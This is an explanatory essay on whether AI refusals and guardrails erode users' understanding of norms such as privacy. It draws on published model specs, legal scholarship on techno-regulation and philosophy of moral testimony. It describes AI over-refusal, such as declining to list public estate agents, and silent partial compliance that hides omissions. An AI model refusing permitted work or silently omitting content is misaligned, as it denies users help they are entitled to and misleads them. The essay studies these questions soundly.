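# Whether AI refusals and built-in guardrails weaken people's understanding of the norms they enforce

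## AI refusals, guardrails and what it means to understand a norm

An AI refusal occurs when an AI system, such as a chatbot, declines to do all or part of what a user asked. Refusals are one kind of guardrail, which is any built-in restriction on what an AI system will accept or produce. Companies add guardrails to keep their products from helping with things such as weapons, fraud and harassment.

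Many of these restrictions enforce norms far older than chatbots, such as the norm against forging a signature or handing out a stranger's address. People have mostly learned such norms from parents, colleagues and their own mistakes. The worry is that once software enforces the norms, people will lose their understanding of the reasons for them. This worry combines the claim that automatic enforcement teaches people nothing about a norm with the much stronger claim that it leaves them understanding the norm less well than they otherwise would. People often present evidence for the weaker claim as evidence for the stronger one.

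### What the user sees

Most refusals come from the model itself. Developers train a large language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) on requests it should decline and reward it for declining them, until it refuses in ordinary sentences.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals by the reason they contain. Bare refusals contain none, while others cite the system's inability to do the task, the company's policy, or the wrongness of the request. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes another form, partial compliance, which is a vague, general answer that looks cooperative and gives no sign that it leaves anything out.

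Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, a model should typically give a brief reason and then whatever safe help it can. If the user openly states an illicit aim, it should simply decline. In one sample exchange, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The approved reply declines and offers information on appealing the insurer's decision or contacting the hospital's billing department. OpenAI marks a flat "Sorry, I can't help with that" as a violation, but the approved reply doesn't explain why forging a signature is wrong either.

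A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it and blocks anything it classes as forbidden. The user may then get no reply from the model. When Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, 2% of the attempts produced only an error message indicating that a safety filter had been triggered. They call this, in some ways, a "maximally bare refusal".

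Restrictions also come from the company that deploys the model. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a summary of the October 2026 revision, OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both. A shop can instruct its assistant never to grant refunds. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI told models not to mislead users by silently applying such instructions. If a developer has ordered metric units and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles, the model should say that it can't answer in miles before giving the distance in kilometres. However, developers may mark instructions as confidential, and models should avoid hinting that hidden instructions exist. A user can therefore run into a limit without learning who set it, and a refund policy can look much like a moral rule.

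Some rules hold whatever the user argues. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls these hard constraints and uses them for some especially high-stakes behaviours. It argues that fixed rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test, but concedes that they can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the root-level rule, which no developer or user can override. In a March 2026 explanation of how its models rank conflicting instructions, OpenAI gave the example of a user who asks for help making a bomb, where the model follows the safety rule over the request. The user sees an ordinary refusal, and notices a difference only if they push back and find that a better explanation of their purpose doesn't change the answer. "Hard constraint" describes how rigid a rule is, and either training or a filter can enforce it.

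Companies have lately tried to rely more on judgement. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the post announcing the October 2026 revision, OpenAI explained that models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't address. The rigid parts of the spec have stayed, though. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the red lines were unchanged and the ranking of instructions was fundamentally the same. The revised explanation of the purpose of root-level rules puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information.

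### Five things a person may have

A norm is a shared standard of what people ought or ought not to do. It has reasons behind it and cases it does not cover. "Having" a norm therefore consists of at least five things, and people often have some without the others.

A new receptionist works at a clinic where staff must not discuss patients. She complies if she doesn't discuss them, even if only because nobody has asked. She knows that the rule exists if she remembers the form she signed. She grasps its reasons if she can explain that patients who fear exposure stop telling their doctors things. She also needs skill in applying the rule to recognize that even confirming an appointment reveals that someone is a patient, and that an ambulance crew does need to hear about an allergy. She accepts the norm if she thinks it is a good one and would keep quiet even where nobody could find out.

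Here, understanding a norm means being able to say why it holds, apply it to new cases and recognise justified exceptions. Internalising a norm means following it because one accepts it, without outside enforcement. A good con artist understands privacy norms very well without accepting them, and many conscientious employees accept rules they couldn't explain.

A guardrail secures compliance only in the sense that the forbidden thing doesn't happen. The person may still have tried to do it and been blocked by the software. Legal scholars use the term techno-regulation for steering behaviour through the design of a technology, which in its strongest form makes violations impossible. The absence of violations under such a system doesn't show whether the other four components are present.

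### A request for a home address

Suppose a user asks an assistant where Dana, a former colleague, lives now, and the assistant refuses.

The norm is that people should not pass on someone's home address without that person's agreement. A stalker or violent ex-partner who has the address knows where to wait, and moving house is much harder than changing a phone number. Dana gave the address to an employer, a bank and a doctor for particular purposes, none of which included informing old workmates, and Dana is not in the conversation to object. Under OpenAI's similar 2025 rule, a model must not supply private information about people even if it is available somewhere online, although what counts as private depends partly on context. For example, a model may give out a mayor's office number but not the mayor's personal number.

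Now suppose that Dana owes the user money and the user has taken the debt to court. In many legal systems the case can't go ahead until the defendant has received the papers, and the defendant's home is a usual place to deliver them. The norm has an exception here, partly for Dana's own sake, since Dana can't answer a lawsuit without knowing about it. The assistant may still have good grounds to refuse, because it can't check the story and a stalker could tell the same one. OpenAI's 2025 rules allowed no "good cause" exception for sensitive personal data. So the refusal may be the right policy for a chatbot and still be a poor guide to what the norm permits a person to do.

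A user learns very little from a bare refusal. "I can't help with that" could mean a technical fault, missing data, a cautious legal department, an actual law or a badly phrased question. The user learns only that this assistant didn't provide the address this time. A refusal phrased as inability ("I don't have access to personal records") may be worse, because it suggests that a tool with better records would be fine to use.

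A refusal that gives reasons could do much more. The assistant might reply that it doesn't give out private individuals' addresses because people can use them to harass someone who had no say in the matter, and that anyone who needs to deliver legal papers can ask the court how to do it. That reply includes the rule, a reason for it and a pointer to the exception, though the user still decides whether to accept it.

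However, some apparent reasons don't explain the norm. A user who is told "My guidelines don't allow it" learns that a rule exists and who made it, but not what it is for. OpenAI preferred this kind of reply on at least one topic. In a sample exchange in the 2025 edition, a user asks why the model won't write erotica. The approved reply cites company policy and adds that the policy may change. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model argues that there are strong reasons for the restriction. This may be sensible for a rule that many adults dispute, but a user who gets the approved reply learns about OpenAI's policy and hardly anything about the norm.

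The last possibility is partial compliance, which here amounts to a silent omission. The assistant suggests professional networking sites and mutual friends but never mentions the address. The user may conclude that it misread the question. Since the reply gives no sign that a norm was involved, the user can't learn from the norm or dispute it.

### Failing to teach and eroding

Failure to teach means people understand or follow a norm no better after automatic enforcement than before it. Erosion means they understand or follow it less well than comparable people who never had the enforcement.

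A hypothetical study illustrates how far the two can diverge. Two similar groups take a test of privacy judgement, scored out of 100, that includes cases like Dana's. One group then uses an assistant with guardrails for a year, the other does not, and both retake the test.

| Invented outcome | Guardrail group, before → after | Comparison group, before → after | Failure to teach? | Erosion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
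| Nothing happens | 60 → 60 | 60 → 60 | Yes | No |
| Others move ahead | 60 → 60 | 60 → 68 | Yes | Yes, 8 points |
| Slower learning | 60 → 65 | 60 → 70 | No | Yes, 5 points |
| Everyone slips | 60 → 54 | 60 → 54 | Yes | No |

Because the groups start with the same score, erosion is the comparison group's final score minus the guardrail group's. If their starting scores had differed, it would be better to subtract the guardrail group's change from the comparison group's change, which in "Others move ahead" is 8 minus 0.

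In "Everyone slips", a researcher who tested only the guardrail group would wrongly blame the guardrail for a decline that happened to everyone. In "Others move ahead", the researcher would miss the erosion because the guardrail group's score doesn't change. In "Slower learning", people improve under the guardrail, but less than they would have without it.

Measuring behaviour instead of test scores is also difficult because the guardrail itself produces the good behaviour while it is running, so people's conduct reveals little about them. A removal test avoids this problem by switching the guardrail off and observing what people do. However, it still measures behaviour, which is not quite the same as understanding, and it needs a comparison group to show whether the guardrail caused any erosion.

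### How erosion could happen, and how the reverse could

There are at least four routes by which a guardrail could erode understanding.

Guardrails may weaken people's understanding of a norm by giving them no occasion to choose. If an assistant always blocks requests for addresses, the user never has to decide whether looking someone up is decent. The same goes for a programmer who builds a staff directory on top of a model and relies on the model's refusals to protect privacy. Neither does anything wrong, but they miss the practice that other people get, which probably leads to the pattern in "Others move ahead".

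Refusals could also weaken understanding by giving verdicts without reasons. A user who sees hundreds of refusals may become good at predicting them. But this limited knowledge fails when a case looks unlike the earlier ones, because the user has no reasons to work from.

People may also mistake a wrongly drawn boundary for the norm itself. The obvious danger is over-refusal, where a system refuses a request it should have met. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for a list of estate agents in Plano, Texas, and the model declines, saying it must protect the privacy of private individuals. OpenAI counted this as a violation because estate agents offer their services to the public. A user who believed the refusal would come away with a false idea of privacy, and the stated reason would make it more convincing. People can also infer too much from what a model permits. OpenAI let its models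 turn an alumni directory supplied by the user into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers, because the user already had the data. Someone who treats the guardrail as the whole of the norm might wrongly infer that circulating the spreadsheet would be all right too.

Disuse of judgement concerns people who already had the skill. A personnel officer who once weighed every request for staff details, but now forwards them all to an assistant, may get slower and worse at weighing them. In this case, the officer's own score should fall, not just lag behind other people's.

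A refusal can also signal and teach a norm, so the effect could go either way. Many people have never thought of an old colleague's address as sensitive. If an AI refuses to give them one, the refusal suggests, just as they ask, that somebody considers the request a problem. If it comes with a decent reason, that may be the first explanation of the norm they have ever had. Companies claim an interest in something like this. According to Newsroom America, the values in OpenAI's revised spec include strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. But a refusal can teach a norm only if the user notices it and attributes it to a norm rather than a malfunction, and if the boundary is roughly in the right place.

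Much also depends on what people would do without the guardrail. If they would otherwise talk to a colleague who asks why they want Dana's address, the guardrail may well replace a lesson about the norm. If they would otherwise buy the address for a few dollars from a search site that doesn't ask why, they lose no such lesson, and even a refusal with no explanation might teach them more.

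## The legal argument that making violations impossible weakens moral judgement

Long before chatbots began refusing requests, legal scholars were worrying about software that leaves people no choice. In 1996 the American law professor Lawrence Lessig observed that an ordinary law always depends on people choosing to obey it, and often they don't. Someone who runs a computer system can keep trespassers out by requiring a password, without having to threaten or persuade anybody. Lessig concluded that people obey such rules "because one can do nothing else", in a passage that *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?* (Brownsword, 2006) quotes at length. Code regulates by fixing what people are able to do, whatever they think of the rule behind it.

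Roger Brownsword, a British legal scholar, extended the point from the internet to technology in general. Gavaghan (2017) explains in *Lex Machina* that Brownsword thinks regulators can appeal to people's morals, appeal to their self-interest, or change what is possible. He calls these the moral, prudential and practical "registers". In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, Brownsword (2019) draws a simpler distinction between rules, which concern what people ought to do, and the hardest kinds of design, which concern only what they can do. His example is London's Gatwick airport, which closed for two days in December 2018 after someone sighted a drone nearby. Some people called for a wider no-fly zone, while others wanted a technology that would make it practically impossible to fly a drone near an airport. A drone owner has to know about a no-fly zone to respect it, but could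 run into the technical barrier without knowing the rule.

### Doing the right thing for the right reason

In a 2006 article, Brownsword asks what would be wrong with using design to prevent wrongdoing, even if it worked perfectly. He compares two imaginary communities that are equally safe. In one, people help to make the rules and could break them, but mostly keep them because they accept them. In the other, well-meaning regulators have made wrongdoing impossible by design, so people have no say in the rules and no choice about whether to follow them.

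To explain why the choice matters, he turns to *A Clockwork Orange*, Anthony Burgess's 1962 novel, in which a doctor uses aversion therapy to stop a violent teenager called Alex from hurting anyone. A chaplain objects that Alex can no longer make moral choices. The doctor answers that he is only concerned with cutting crime. The chaplain would even say that choosing to do wrong is better than being conditioned to do right. Brownsword thinks this goes too far, since Alex's victims need to be alive before they can lead moral lives, but he accepts a milder version. His argument runs roughly as follows:

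1. A moral community needs people who do the right thing for the right reason, and not just from fear or self-interest.
2. People can do the right thing for the right reason only if they have a real option to do wrong.
3. Design can remove that option.
4. Therefore, design can remove something that a moral community needs.

Premise 1 is a judgement about value, and no experiment could refute it. Brownsword connects it with human dignity, which he thinks people express by freely choosing to do right. He also argues, more practically, that nobody is morally omniscient. If regulators build in a mistaken rule, people who notice the mistake can't act on their better judgement.

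Premise 2 is a conceptual claim about what acting for a reason involves, so we can test it with cases. Suppose a driver keeps to 20 miles an hour because children play in the street, and doesn't know that her car couldn't have gone any faster. She seems to do the right thing for the right reason, even though she couldn't have sped. If that is correct, the premise is too strong. Perhaps to act for a reason she only needs to believe that she has a choice, or to have had real choices at other times.

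Premise 3 is a factual claim about technology, and passwords already make it true in a small way.

So far the conclusion isn't about anyone's judgement getting weaker. A person who has never had a chance to steal might still explain perfectly well why stealing is wrong. To get from lost choices to erosion, the argument needs two more premises:

5. People acquire and keep good moral judgement by making real choices.
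6. Design will remove so many of these choices, or such important ones, that the rest won't give people enough practice.

Premises 5 and 6 are empirical predictions, and they could easily be false even if the first three premises are true. Premise 5 would be doubtful if people who had lived under automatic enforcement for years could judge new cases as well as people who hadn't. Premise 6 would be doubtful if those people still had plenty of similar choices to make. A removal test can help test both premises if it looks at people's reasons as well as their conduct.

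In *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, a later article on smart machines, Brownsword himself says only that a culture of relying on them "might compromise" the conditions for people's moral development. He comes closest to premise 5 in a 2006 article, where he looks for a middle way between his two communities. If technology only detects crime and never prevents it, everyone keeps the option to do wrong, but near-certain punishment would probably leave most people complying out of fear. If technology prevents only the gravest crimes, it takes away the choice exactly where the reasons for respecting other people are most compelling. He even imagines giving potential victims a lightweight flak jacket that they can't take off, so that attacking them feels like hitting a brick wall. He suspects that this fails too, because an act that can't hurt anyone is hardly wrongdoing, and people may not learn to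 do right unless they can do real wrong. He ends the article without choosing either community or finding a convincing middle way.

### Locks, cars and the loss of agency

The Canadian legal scholar Ian Kerr made the prediction about learning much more directly. In *Digital Locks and the Automation of Virtue* (2010), he argues that widespread, state-backed use of digital locks would impair people's moral development. Digital locks are technical restrictions on what people can do with the devices and files they use. Kerr thinks they would impede both people's ability and their desire to cultivate the practical wisdom they need, meaning a trained sense of what a situation calls for. His prediction treats moral judgement as a skill that needs exercise (premise 5) and depends on locks being widespread (premise 6).

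Shortly after Hurricane Katrina devastated New Orleans, Kerr first came across supermarket trolleys with wheels that lock. In an example that Gavaghan retells, he wondered what would have happened if the wheels had locked on the trolleys that people in New Orleans had been using out of necessity. Taking a trolley is normally wrong, but part of understanding the norm is seeing that it didn't cover this case. Locked wheels would have stopped people from acting on that insight, but the example doesn't show whether they would also, over the years, have stopped people from having it.

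In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), the American law professor Michael Rich uses the term "impossibility structures" for government mandates that aim to make a kind of crime practically impossible for everyone. Traditional law enforcement tells people they "shouldn't" commit a crime, while an impossibility structure means they "can't". His main example is the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety, which the US government and carmakers are developing to keep cars from starting for drunk drivers. An alcohol interlock, which makes the driver pass a breath test before the engine will start, fits his definition if the government requires it in all new cars, but not if a court orders it for one convicted drunk driver. Field trials of interlocks have mostly followed convicted drivers, so their results bear only indirectly on his case.

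Rich's list of possible harms from impossibility structures includes undermining the criminal justice system's educational function and stifling discussion about the underlying laws. In his newspaper column *When preventing crime stunts moral growth*, he asks whether we should keep people from being able to choose to break the law. In a passage quoted by Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, he accepts perfect prevention for strict-liability crimes, which don't depend on the offender's intentions, but rejects it for most others because it threatens freedom of thought.

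Rich also predicts that making violations impossible could strengthen norms. If nobody can do something, people may come to see it as "not done" and put pressure on anyone who still wants to do it, which might even make the technology less necessary. He sees a danger in this as well, because the same process could produce citizens who comply unthinkingly with unimportant norms. Counting violations could therefore miss a loss of understanding, since people could follow a norm more faithfully after years of automatic enforcement and still have less idea of what it is for.

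In *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, William Lucy, a legal philosopher at Durham, imagines replacing much of private law with technology overnight. Contracts execute automatically, cars can't crash, and electronic fences enforce property boundaries. He argues that people in this world would have less agency than they do now. By agency he means roughly the capacity to know one's surroundings, deliberate about them and control what one does.

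This requires a way of counting agency. Lucy adapts one from the work of the philosophers Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter on measuring freedom, which counts the kinds of action open to a person that could all occur together. Suppose I can walk down a street, take a glass of orange juice from someone's premises, drink it, and walk away. An electronic fence stops you from reaching the juice, so you can only walk down the street and walk away. I have one more opportunity for agency than you do. Two societies could be compared by the total number of such opportunities in each. Measuring people's overall agency would also require counting the actions that other people make unavailable to them. Lucy admits that this would be very complicated in real conditions.

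Even if the counting works, Lucy's argument supports the claim that design takes something from people but leaves open whether their moral judgement gets worse. You may know exactly why it is wrong to take a stranger's juice, and the fence doesn't make you forget. Lucy deliberately defines agency so thinly that many animals have it, and his definition doesn't require a grasp of moral reasons. He also recognises that most of the lost opportunities are opportunities to break the law. One can regret losing them only if agency has some value apart from what people do with it.

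### The case for barriers

The most obvious reply, which Brownsword discusses at length, is that potential victims gain. No punishment can restore a life that Alex has taken. People who live in fear of him lose choices and can't get on with their own plans, so a barrier that stops him may well leave the community with more freedom overall. As the flak jacket example shows, if people have to be able to do serious harm in order to become good, others have to remain vulnerable for the sake of that education, without being asked. Rich adds that would-be offenders benefit. They avoid prison, which he says costs a little under $24,000 per prisoner per year, and their families avoid the strain. Police no longer need to stop innocent people to look for a crime that can't happen.

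It is hard to see how an appeal to virtue could outweigh all this for something like drunk driving. But a barrier could be well worth having even if it weakens people's judgement, so the reply doesn't settle whether it does.

Another reply challenges premise 6. People who can't commit crimes still have to decide whether to be patient, generous or honest with their friends, and Gavaghan suggests that they may keep "ample scope" for virtue. Lucy considers a similar objection, that technology could free people from dull legal chores and let them exercise their agency in more fulfilling ways. He answers that this is unlikely because the companies behind these technologies have shown little respect for their users' agency and privacy. That isn't a very good answer, since a company can treat its customers' privacy badly and still leave them with plenty of moral decisions. A better answer is that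 moral practice in one area may not carry over to another. Years of being kind to the neighbours won't necessarily teach a receptionist that confirming an appointment gives away a patient's secret. Only evidence can settle how far moral practice carries over.

Physical barriers are also very old. Lucy counts fences, safes and perhaps even pyramids as early examples of techno-regulation. Gavaghan points out that we lock the door when we leave the house rather than rely on other people's consciences. People have used locks for thousands of years and still seem to understand that burglary is wrong. This is decent evidence that a barrier can exist alongside a healthy norm, but burglary is an easy case because parents, schools, religions and courts all teach that stealing is wrong. People have far fewer chances to learn a norm about, say, sharing a colleague's personal data, so a barrier there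 might replace one of the only ways they would learn it.

In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (*Cambridge Law Journal*, 2025), Ződi and Bódig warn against exaggerating how new this is. They agree that when design makes a violation impossible, people no longer receive guidance about what they ought to do. But they object that Brownsword and Lucy compare design with a picture of law in which citizens know a general rule, think about it, and argue over it in court if necessary. Much of modern law was never like that. Safety standards for buildings, vehicles and factories spell out what people must do, often step by step, and leave little room for disputes. Such rules go back to the industrial revolution and spread widely in the 1960s and 1970s. Filling in a compliance checklist gives people little practice in moral reasoning, so if a checklist is the realistic alternative to a technical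 barrier, they lose much less when the barrier is introduced.

Ződi and Bódig also think it is misleading to say that design simply lacks an "ought", because the "ought" moves to other people. A car that can't speed takes a decision away from its driver, but the engineers, owners and officials responsible for it still have rules to follow and judgements to make. Ződi and Bódig don't dismiss the worry, and they call this shift momentous in practical terms. A study of erosion that looked only at users could miss part of the effect, because some people may get less practice in applying a norm while a smaller group gets more.

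Gavaghan asks which objections to technological enforcement concern the technology itself. The Mosquito, for example, is a device that drives teenagers away from shops with an irritating sound that most people over about 25 can't hear. Some critics say it discriminates against the young, an objection that would also apply to a sign telling them to keep out. The objection that the sound causes them discomfort does concern the technology. To separate the two sorts of objection, he asks four things about any such measure: whether people can see it, whether it allows exceptions in an emergency, whether it enforces a rule they have already agreed on democratically, and whether it is more intrusive than ordinary enforcement.

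Gavaghan calls the worry about virtue perhaps the most amorphous of the concerns, and he wonders whether his own unease is just conservatism. But he takes the loss of flexibility seriously. In one New Zealand case, a man charged with drunk driving said he had been taking a badly bleeding friend to hospital, and the court accepted this as a defence. An interlock might have stopped him from driving. Gavaghan suggests a possible override that would let the driver start the car but alert the police. The driver would then have to judge whether the emergency was real and defend that judgement afterwards, which seems like the kind of practice that premise 5 calls for. However, Gavaghan notes that drunk people may not be very good at weighing risks.

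Gavaghan also takes visibility seriously. When steel spikes appeared outside a block of flats in London to stop homeless people from sleeping there, they caused a public outcry, and probably got more people thinking about homelessness than most awareness campaigns do. A flowerbed in the same spot would have kept rough sleepers away just as well, and hardly anyone would have noticed. The Dutch philosopher Bibi van den Berg made the same point in an interview with Braun (2016), in *Resistance is futile!*. She has no objection to most speed bumps, but it bothers her that people don't recognise most built-in rules as rules and so never think about whether they are any good. If she and Gavaghan are right, barriers that people notice could make them think harder about a norm, and the danger comes mainly from barriers they don't notice.

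### Refusals and turnstiles

Nearly all of these authors had in mind something like a ticket gate at a railway station, which keeps people off the platform unless they have paid. The most important difference for the argument is that an AI refusal usually leaves other means open. If an assistant won't help someone copy a doctor's signature, the person can still copy it by hand. Premise 3 is therefore mostly false of refusals, and the person can still do the right thing for the right reason by deciding not to copy the signature.

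In this respect a refusal is more like a shopkeeper declining to sell fireworks to a twelve-year-old, and people learn many norms from experiences like that. Rich leaves private security measures out of his definition partly because they have gaps, since some homeowners will never put bars on their windows unless the government makes them. Similarly, one company's guardrails don't restrict people who use another company's model.

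However, people can lose the ways around a refusal. Suppose that a clinic lets its staff reach patient records only through an assistant. If the assistant refuses to show a receptionist a record, she has no other way to see it. The same would be true more widely if every major model had the same restrictions and people did most of their reading, writing and searching through these models. Gavaghan observes that a restriction on a platform with billions of users can affect more people than many laws do. So the argument from impossibility could become stronger as people depend more on assistants, even if the refusals stay the same.

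A chatbot can explain why it won't hand out a private address, whereas a ticket gate can't explain why fare-dodging is unfair to other passengers. A refusal that includes such an explanation belongs to Brownsword's moral register, because it offers the user a reason and leaves them to decide whether to accept it. A bare "I can't help with that" is a hybrid, because it uses the language of impossibility for something that is possible but that somebody has decided against. Most people who meet a ticket gate know that they are supposed to pay, but people who meet a bare refusal may still be able to do what they asked about without knowing that anything is wrong with it.

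Van den Berg notes that a driver with a speeding ticket can tell a judge that his partner was in labour, while a station gate stays shut however good the reason. A chatbot falls somewhere in between, because it can change its answer in response to an explanation unless a hard constraint applies. Explaining why a case is exceptional may give a user some practice in thinking about the norm. But the model usually can't check the explanation, so a convincing lie works as well as the truth, and the user could just as easily be practising lying. Some legal theorists, as Ződi and Bódig mention in discussing Mireille Hildebrandt's work, want systems that people can properly contest, which is different from persuading a chatbot to change its answer.

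Refusals are also inconsistent. A model may turn down a request and then grant it when the user changes a few words. This keeps the user's options open, which should address the concern of Brownsword's chaplain. But it could teach the norm less well than a gate that never opens, because someone who gets a different answer each time might reasonably conclude that the rule is arbitrary or that it is about wording. The older literature offers little on this problem because it mainly addresses the dangers of enforcement that works too well.

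The classic argument applies almost unchanged to partial compliance, where a model leaves something out without telling the user. Gavaghan compares New Zealand's filter against child abuse material, which shows users a notice when it blocks their request, with an imagined filter that silently removes some search results. People using the imagined filter would have no reason to suspect that a rule was at work, so they could hardly question it. An open refusal is like the New Zealand filter. Partial compliance is like the imagined one, because users who don't know a norm has been applied haven't chosen to respect it.

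People can usually still do wrong after an ordinary refusal, so the case for erosion has to rest on what refusals teach them. But users have no say in the rules. The people who write a company's guardrails have to work out what privacy requires, argue about exceptions and revise their mistakes, while users see only the result. This is the shift from users to designers that Ződi and Bódig describe. Brownsword thought that citizens should have a chance to help make the rules as well as a chance to keep them. A refusal takes away much less of the chance to keep the rules than a locked gate does, but it gives users no chance to help make them.

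## Philosophical arguments about following verdicts without their reasons

Brownsword worried that people would lose the option to do wrong. Most chatbot users still have that option, but they may receive many verdicts with little explanation. Philosophers have long disagreed about how bad it is to follow a moral verdict without knowing the reasons for it, though they were mostly thinking of verdicts from judges, priests and friends.

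### Accepting a rule and predicting a refusal

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished between accepting a rule, which he called the internal point of view, and merely taking an interest in what happens to people who break it. As Shapiro explains in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), people who take the internal point of view intend to follow the rule, criticise others who break it, regard such criticism as legitimate, and use words like "ought" and "wrong". People who take an external point of view don't accept the rule. Some only want to describe how a group behaves. Others, like the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, obey the law only to avoid punishment.

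Hart argued against theories that say "you have an obligation to do this" just means "you will probably suffer if you don't". Suppose a church expects men to take off their hats. A visitor who only predicts how the congregation will react has no reason to take his off when the church is empty. A man who accepts the rule takes his hat off anyway, and thinks he did wrong if he forgets.

A user who sees only bare refusals is in much the same position as the visitor. After enough attempts, the user may know that requests for a "home address" fail and that requests for "contact details" sometimes work. This is real knowledge, but it consists of predictions and gives the user no grounds for criticising a friend who gets the address some other way. A reply like "My guidelines don't allow it" adds only what Hart called an external statement, which reports that somebody has a rule without endorsing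 it.

Hart also wanted legal theory to account for the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if someone tells him what it is. A refusal without reasons is less useful to him than to the bad man. The bad man only wants to know what he can get away with, and he learns that from the refusal. The puzzled man still doesn't know whether he did anything wrong by asking.

However, many users already accept the norm against handing out addresses, and a refusal doesn't make them stop accepting it. Shapiro also stresses that, for Hart, people can accept a rule out of self-interest, unthinking tradition or a wish to do as others do, even if they think it morally objectionable. So a user could take the internal point of view towards privacy without knowing what privacy is for.

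### Knowing that something is wrong and understanding why

The philosopher Alison Hills gives the most detailed account of what such a user lacks. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), she uses "pure moral testimony" to mean a moral claim given without reasons. In one of her examples, a meat-eater called Eleanor begins to have doubts and asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor takes her friend's word for it. If the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but according to Hills she still doesn't understand why.

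Hills spells out this understanding as a set of abilities. Let p be a moral claim, such as "you shouldn't pass on Dana's address without asking", and let q be the reason for it, such as "someone could use it to harass Dana". Let p′ and q′ be a similar claim and reason, perhaps about Dana's usual running route. Someone who understands why p can, in the right circumstances:

1. follow another person's explanation of why p;
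2. explain why p in their own words;
3. conclude that p from the information that q;
4. conclude that p′ from the information that q′;
5. give q as the explanation when told that p;
6. give q′ as the explanation when told that p′.

A user who has memorised p may have none of these abilities. One who has memorised p and q together could manage the fifth, but might still be unable to work out the running route case. Hills therefore compares understanding to know-how, which people usually have to develop through practice and can't get just from being told things. So even a refusal that comes with a good reason may not be enough to give the user understanding.

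*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* is more hopeful. It distinguishes deferring to a speaker from a more cooperative kind of testimony, which it argues can be a source of moral understanding. A chatbot that gives its reason and answers follow-up questions seems closer to this than Eleanor's friend does, but only experiments, such as one that compared chatbot advice with and without reasons, can show whether users learn from it. A bare refusal such as "I can't help with that" gives people less than Eleanor got, because it makes no moral claim, while her friend at least told her that something was wrong.

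Hills thinks understanding matters partly because it helps people judge other cases correctly and partly because of what she calls moral worth, which means doing the right thing for the right reasons. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does it for profit. Hills adds a third who means well but gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. She thinks his action is right but has no moral worth, because he didn't choose it for the reasons that make it right.

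That seems too strict. Howell (2012) points out in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* that somebody can learn from a priest that lying is wrong and then tell the truth because lying is wrong, not because the priest said so. The person got the belief from the priest, but the priest needn't be part of their reason for acting on it.

Philosophers also disagree about the list of abilities. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that the list is too narrow, partly because it can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. Someone who has been stalked may grasp why addresses are sensitive better than someone who can recite all the arguments. If so, testing people only on whether they can explain a norm could miss some of what they understand.

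### An app that always gives the right answer

Howell's own worry is about character. He imagines a Google app, Google Morals, that answers moral questions as easily as Google Maps gives directions. To rule out the objection that the app might be wrong, he supposes that moral questions have true answers and that we know the app is reliable. Relying on it still seems worse than relying on Google Maps.

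Hills's account explains part of this, since the app gives answers without understanding. But Howell invents two characters to show that the account is incomplete. Urkel has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he asks the app whether causing needless pain is bad and reasons flawlessly from its answer. He can explain his views at length. Ursula can't explain much, but she reliably does the right thing and has the appropriate feelings about it. Howell finds something important and admirable in her that Urkel lacks.

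He thinks the problem is that beliefs people hold on someone else's say-so tend to be isolated from the rest of their character. A generous person has beliefs about giving, wants to give and feels good about it, and these support one another. Someone who learns from the app that giving is right gets only the belief. They may not care about it, may not see when it conflicts with their other beliefs, and can't defend it to people who disagree except by pointing to the app.

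Hills replies that this needn't happen. A belief someone takes on trust may fit well with their other beliefs, and trusting a reliable source could be the first step towards integrating it. Howell's definition of deference allows for this, because a person who hears a verdict and later sees the reasons for it is no longer deferring. He also concedes that people should often defer, and that children have to. He claims that a person who defers is worse off in one respect than someone who reached the same belief without deferring.

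This is mostly a claim about falling short of an ideal. In reply to Hills, the philosophy blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives people knowledge at best, and that this is often less than ideal, but denies that relying on it is therefore bad or that people would understand more if they ignored it. Eleanor didn't understand the ethics of meat before she asked, so her friend's answer didn't reduce her understanding. Showing erosion would require showing that she would otherwise have worked it out. Howell says that deference can undermine virtues or frustrate their development, which would be erosion, but he supports this with thought experiments, not evidence about real people.

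People consult the Google Morals app because they want a moral answer, while most users who get a refusal from a chatbot wanted something else. Howell distinguishes deferring in belief from deferring only in action, as when he wears the shirt his wife recommends without forming a view about whether it looks best. A user who gives up after a refusal may not even be deferring in action, since the system didn't do what they asked. Howell's argument applies much better to people who come to believe that whatever the chatbot refuses is wrong.

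### Skills that people stop practising

The philosopher Shannon Vallor describes how understanding could decline over time. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2014) argues that information technologies could cause "moral deskilling", a loss of moral skills, and discusses automated weapons, new media and social robots as examples. Vallor compares this to twentieth-century automation, which reduced the value of skills that machinists and artisans had spent years acquiring. Vallor considers moral skills prerequisites for practical wisdom and good character, so losing them would do more damage than losing a trade.

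This argument, like Kerr's prediction about digital locks, treats moral judgement as a skill that needs exercise, so people who already have it can lose it once a machine makes those judgements for them. In Tech Ethics Lab's *Dr. Shannon Vallor Explains ‘Virtue Ethics and Technomoral Futures’ on Lab Podcast*, Vallor connects this with the old idea that habits shape character, since new technologies change people's habits.

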